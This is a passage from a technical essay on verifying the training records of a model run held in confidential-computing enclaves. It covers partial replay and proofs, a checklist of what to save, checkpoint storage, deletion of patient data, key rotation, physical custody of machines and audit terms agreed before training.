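Proofs take so much computation that a developer can prove only a small part of a run. This may be enough if the exposure window was short. Suppose one host restarted with an old version of the TDX module, and its owner corrected the mistake after it had affected four segments. Proving those four would take as much computation as four complete runs, or 160 days on the original cluster. Like a partial replay, a partial proof doesn't work if a key has leaked.

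The developer could also split the run so that the auditor replays the segments that contain only public text and the developer proves the segments that contain patient records. However, training programs usually shuffle their data, which spreads the records over the whole run. Splitting the run helps only if the developer trained on the hospital's data in a separate phase.

Proving a random sample of single steps seems to take even less compute. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove only the parts of training that a verifier picks at random. If each segment of the invented run has 500 steps, and proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it, the original cluster needs a little under two hours to prove one step.

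But in April the developer committed only to the start and end of each segment, so it would have to commit to the steps in between after the dispute has begun. A dishonest developer could compute 499 of the 500 steps correctly and put the whole discrepancy into the remaining one. The auditor would then need proofs of 475 steps for a 95 percent chance of finding it, which takes almost as much computation as proving the entire segment.

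A second party that is allowed to see the data can narrow the dispute more reliably. For example, the hospital could have its own specialists rerun the disputed segment. If their result differs from the developer's, the two sides can compare hashes to narrow the dispute to one step, much as Verde's referee does. If each comparison halves the number of steps in dispute, about nine comparisons are enough for 500 steps. The developer then has to prove only the one remaining step to a court that is not allowed to see the patient records. As in Verde, both sides must use arithmetic that gives bit-for-bit identical results.

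## What to record during training

Replay and cryptographic proof both need files that nobody can recreate. The developer of the invented run has to decide by 1 March what to save, without knowing which flaw will emerge or which part of the run it will affect. Of the records, only the training data and the checkpoints take up much space.

### The checklist

| What to save | Why the auditor needs it | What happens without it |
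|---|---|---|
| Quotes, with the certificate chains, version numbers and hashes behind them | To see which software and patch level each host reported | The auditor has only the developer's account |
| Collateral and revocation lists from the day of each quote | To repeat the original check | Nobody can show that a quote that fails today used to pass |
| An outside timestamp for each checkpoint commitment | To recognise a backdated history | One leaked key makes the quotes void |
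| Code, compiler and driver versions | To rebuild the training program | Harmless rounding differences look like tampering |
| Random seeds and the order of the data | To feed in the same batches | Even an honest segment fails to match |
| The data, or a guaranteed way to retrieve it | To replay segments and search for disputed documents | Neither is possible |
| Intermediate states | To start a replay partway through | Every replay starts from the first day |
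| The verifier software | To read old quotes and identify faulty checks | The auditor can't tell whether a flawed version passed the quote |

The training record should include the quotes themselves, not just a note that they passed in April. Each host should also produce a quote at every checkpoint, because a quote describes the host only at the moment of signing. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured about one second per quote, so 1,000 quotes would add about 17 minutes to the 40-day training run.

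Intel's certification service can return either the certificate for a particular TCB level or all of a machine's certificates. The developer should save the full set so that, if Intel later revokes only the certificate that a forger used, the auditor can still find its serial number and connect it to the host.

As collateral, the developer needs to save the revocation lists, the TCB table and the quoting enclave's identity data, which Intel shows as inputs to its verifier. It should save both the early and the standard versions of the TCB table, along with NVIDIA's signed responses about the GPUs. These files are small, and some are hard to get later.

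A timestamp on the finished attestation rules out only forgeries made after that date. Timestamping every checkpoint and its quote during training protects more of the run. If somebody copies a host's key on 1 April, the first 775 segments have timestamps from before the theft, and the auditor can concentrate on the other 225.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) automates part of this record-keeping. It hashes the inputs and outputs of each operation, from preparing the data to deploying the model, and an enclave signs a record of the operation. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for the operation's inputs, so an auditor can trace a model back through its training to the raw data. The records go into an append-only log based on Sigstore's.

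In preliminary tests, which fine-tuned existing models, this lengthened training by less than 8 percent. Spoczynski and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work, and they assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. If one is found, the enclave's signatures become as doubtful as its quotes. The log can still show what the developer had committed to and when, as long as someone other than the developer operates it. But a lost file can't be recovered from the log, which contains only the file's hash.

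The developer should save the built training program as well as its source code, because the compiler may be hard to find in ten years. The compiler version should still be recorded, since an auditor has to repeat the build to confirm the enclave's measurement. The record should also include the GPU model, the number of machines and how they combined their gradients.

A seed reproduces the order of the data only if the shuffling software hasn't changed, so it is safer to save the order too. For a hypothetical run that read 1 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, a list of sequence numbers would take about 1 GB, while the tokens themselves would take 4 TB at 4 bytes each. A list of web addresses is a poor substitute for the tokens because pages change and disappear.

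*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) links the verifier software to the evidence. Each attestation names a small portable program that can check it. A general-purpose verifier runs this program in isolation and includes the program's hash in the signed result. After a fault like the one Intel disclosed in its verification library in August 2026, an auditor could use the hash to find out whether the faulty version had accepted a particular quote.

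TrustMee already handles quotes from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. The developer should save the checking program as well as its download address, which may stop working. The auditor must also confirm that the program comes from a party it trusts, because a dishonest developer could supply one that accepts everything. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that the hardware never signs a false statement, so their method preserves the old check but doesn't make it reliable if that assumption fails.

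### Storage for the invented run

In a common set-up, a checkpoint needs 2 bytes per parameter for the working weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. At 14 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model takes 98 GB, and 1,000 take 98 TB. The developer can save space by deleting most of the checkpoints but keeping all 1,000 hashes, which take 32 KB in total.

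| States kept | Storage | Most replay needed for one disputed segment |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 98 TB | 1 segment, or 57.6 minutes |
| Every tenth | 9.8 TB | 10 segments, or 9.6 hours |
| Every hundredth | 0.98 TB | 100 segments, or 4 days |
| None | 0 | 1,000 segments, or 40 days |

If the trainer saves only every tenth state, an auditor who can reproduce the arithmetic bit for bit reruns training from the previous saved state to the end of the disputed segment and compares hashes. This takes 5.5 segments on average. If rounding differs, no hash will match, so the auditor always has to continue to the next saved state and compare the weights. The tolerance also has to be looser, because rounding differences have had ten segments to grow.

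Deleting states on a fixed schedule also helps a developer who wants to cheat. If ten of the 1,000 segments are false and every state is saved, replaying 258 random segments gives the auditor a 95 percent chance of including at least one false segment. If only every tenth state is kept, the auditor has to replay blocks of ten segments, and the developer can put all the false segments into one block. The auditor then has to replay 95 of the 100 blocks for the same chance of catching it, which takes 38 days on the original cluster.

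The developer can avoid this problem by keeping every state until the run ends and letting the auditor choose 258 segments at random. The developer then deletes all states except those at the start and end of the chosen segments, which leaves at most 516 states, or about 51 TB. But if a flaw discovered later affects only a few segments, the sample may not include any of them.

The invented run's 98 TB of checkpoints fits on a handful of large hard disks, so the developer has little reason to delete any. A model with 1 trillion parameters would need 14 TB per checkpoint, or 14,000 TB for 1,000 of them, and the developer would probably have to choose which ones to keep.

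A developer who may need a cryptographic proof should add a second set of hashes, made with a function that takes little compute to prove. It can't add these hashes later for states it has deleted.

### When the data has to go

The hospital's contract may require the developer to delete the patient records after training. A patient may also ask for erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation has exceptions, for example where another law requires an organisation to keep the data, but a private audit agreement is unlikely to count as one.

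The damage depends on how the records are spread over the run. If training used 1,000 patient records once each, in random order, about 63 percent of the segments contain at least one. With 10,000 records, practically every segment does. The auditor can't replay a segment exactly if even one of its records is missing.

If a segment's record is missing, the auditor can still check later segments whose starting states the developer saved. If the developer saved the starting state of only every tenth segment, a record missing from the third segment in a block of ten also prevents the auditor from replaying the next seven.

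The developer can limit the loss by training on the hospital's data in a separate phase and saving the states before and after it. If this phase fills the last 50 segments, the auditor can still check the first 950 after the hospital's data is deleted. The model may be slightly worse because the hospital's data is not shuffled in with the rest.

The developer can keep commitments after the data is deleted, but a plain hash of a short patient record may reveal the record, since anyone can hash guesses until one matches. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete the number along with the record. Checkpoints are harder to deal with because a model can memorise parts of its training data, so the hospital may reasonably want them deleted too.

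The best solution is for an auditor to replay the affected segments before the deletion date and publish a signed, timestamped result. A flaw later discovered in the original hosts doesn't affect that result, but everyone else has to trust the auditor because nobody can repeat the work after that date.

Alternatively, the hospital can keep the records and promise to provide them in a dispute. The hashes would show whether its copy had changed. This fails if the hospital corrects a record in the meantime or has to erase it as well.

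Whatever the arrangement, the developer should log each deletion on the day it happens, with the reason, the affected segments and a timestamp from an outside party. Otherwise the developer could delete inconvenient data after a dispute has begun and blame privacy law.

### New keys, fresh quotes and a second vendor

The developer can also limit in advance how much of the run a flaw would put in doubt. If the training software signs its own checkpoints, it can replace its signing key every day. Each time, it puts the new public key in a fresh quote, signs it with the old private key, and then destroys that private key. Someone who copies the key on day 25 can't produce new signatures for the 600 segments from earlier days.

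*A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) uses related methods to show that a person typed a document. An enclave signs a checkpoint every 30 seconds with its own key and obtains a fresh quote after a set number of checkpoints. If it crashes, the restarted enclave continues the chain of checkpoints and adds a marker with the length of the gap. A training run should have such markers too, because without them an auditor can't tell a crash from a stretch of training that the developer removed.

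Replacing keys doesn't help if the host can read the enclave's memory throughout the run, because the host can copy each key before the software destroys it. It also doesn't help if an attacker has stolen a certification key, because the attacker can sign a quote for any new key. The auditor can only infer from the measured code that the software destroyed the old keys.

If the software saves its private key to disk so that it can recover from a crash, the host can keep a copy of the encrypted file and wait for a flaw that lets it decrypt the file. It is safer to create a new key after every crash.

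If a fix for the TDX module is released during the run, the developer should obtain a last quote under the old version and stop at a committed checkpoint. It can then install the fix, start a new virtual machine from that checkpoint, and obtain a fresh quote. Updating the module while the virtual machine keeps running is not enough, because a program that the host had already altered would remain in place. A restart removes the altered program but not any changes it made to the weights, so the auditor may still have to replay the training done before the fix.

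Using machines from two vendors helps only if both do the same work. Splitting the work evenly between Intel and AMD machines means a flaw in either puts the shared weights in doubt. An attacker has to compromise both if they run the same segments and compare results. Repeating every segment doubles the computation, but repeating a random quarter of them on the second vendor's machines would add only about 25 percent.

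The second vendor weakens secrecy, because a flaw in either system can then expose the hospital's records. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes the same argument about using several operators. Integrity improves because one honest operator can detect a discrepancy, but each additional operator is another place where data can leak. Some attacks also affect both vendors. DDRop broke both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and a developer who owns both sets of machines has physical access to all of them.

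### Who could reach the machines

A quote doesn't record who had physical access to the host. Intel tells people who rely on its platforms to understand how well the hardware is physically protected, and is developing a way for operators to provide some of the evidence. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), sets out the format. A platform owner, such as a cloud company, signs a statement that links a platform's identifier to a named owner. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence.

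Intel doesn't sign these endorsements, so the auditor has to decide whose signature to accept. A developer that owns its hosts could truthfully endorse them as its own, but the auditor would then learn only that the developer, the party it suspects, had access to them.

Endorsements from Intel's generator last five years by default, and the format has no way to revoke an individual endorsement. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to choose shorter periods and suggest renewing endorsements at each TCB recovery. The developer has to save the endorsement from the time of training, along with the signer's certificates, because the renewal address in the file leads to a later version. The auditor can then check the saved endorsement as of a date in March, since the verifier lets its user set the date.

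An endorsement identifies a machine's owner but not the software that controls the host, according to *Mind the Gap* by Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in TDX machines. An operator could therefore run a modified hypervisor on an endorsed machine. A stolen machine also keeps its identifier unless it is factory reset, so it can continue to pass verification until the endorsement expires or the operator acts. The same is true of a machine that a corrupt operator hands over.

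Flashbots' own design, Data Center Execution Assurance, also covers the host's software. It compares measurements from the enclave with those from a TPM, a component that separately records what the server loaded at start-up. The design requires cloud companies to provide access to the TPM and support measured start-up, and not all of them do. Flashbots has built a prototype on Google's cloud.

Proof of Cloud is meant for cases where the operator can't or won't sign an endorsement. An alliance of companies is building it. zkVerify (2025), one of the members, describes it as a shared public registry that links hardware identities to verified locations. The Ritual essay reports that only the first level is in operation, in which human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. The witnesses have to check each processor separately, so the method doesn't scale well. Their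 check also doesn't show who opened the server afterwards. The alliance plans continuous monitoring but hasn't deployed it.

Many old runs predate these schemes or used machines they don't cover. The same essay found no signed statement of custody for TDX machines on Google's cloud, and no announced AMD equivalent of Intel's endorsement. Benny_Intel announced on Intel's forum, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, that the first release of Intel's tool extracts platform identifiers from quotes, certificates and manifests.

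A developer can at least save those identifiers and ask the operator for a signed list of the machines and their locations. It should request the door records and maintenance reports as soon as the run ends, before the operator deletes them. These records are better evidence of a leak date than an endorsement is, but they depend on the operator's honesty.

### What to agree before training

The developer and the auditor should agree on the rules before training, while neither knows which side a rule will favour. They first need to decide which events reopen an old attestation. New CVEs shouldn't be the only trigger, because Intel doesn't plan to issue them for certain physical attacks on encrypted memory. Credible published research and revoked keys should also be triggers.

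The agreement should require both checks of each quote, using the early tables for the older check. It should set a maximum age for a host's TCB level and name the verifier's version. It should also set in advance the replay tolerance and the number of times an auditor repeats a replay that doesn't match, since a developer will want loose limits once a segment has failed.

A sensible minimum retention period is the model's working life plus several years. Two years would be too short, since the Downfall vulnerability became public many years after the first affected processors went on sale. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, which is a useful benchmark, although that duty doesn't cover every checkpoint.

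A third party should hold a second copy of the records, because the developer might lose or deliberately destroy its own. Once a year, the auditor should retrieve a random segment and replay it. This takes under an hour on hardware like the original cluster, and it would reveal a missing driver or an unreadable disk while someone can still fix the problem. The agreement should also specify who will keep suitable GPUs available.

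Deciding who pays for a full audit is harder. A hospital or a small publisher may never be able to afford one if the auditor's side always pays, but making the developer always pay would let a competitor impose large costs on it with a weak accusation.

A reasonable compromise is for the developer to set aside money for 29 replays, which would use about 3 percent of the original computation. Anyone who wants more replays pays for them in advance and gets a refund if a segment fails. A developer that ran its hosts without installing a published fix should pay for all 258 replays, because it could have avoided the doubt by installing the fix.

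The rules for missing records should ensure that a developer never gains by losing a file. If a host's quotes are missing, the auditor should treat the host as unattested, and the claim of exclusion fails for the whole model. If the April collateral is missing, the auditor should apply the strictest tables still available for that date. A segment chosen for replay still counts as a failed replay if its data or starting state is missing.

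A lawful deletion that the developer logged at the time should be treated differently. The affected segments should count as unverified, and the agreement should limit their number. A 5 percent limit would allow 50 unverified segments in the invented run. If the run exceeded the limit, the claims of origin and exclusion would count as unsupported when the suspension ends. A regulator who fears a backdoor should not accept even 50 unverified segments and should insist on a replay before the deletion.
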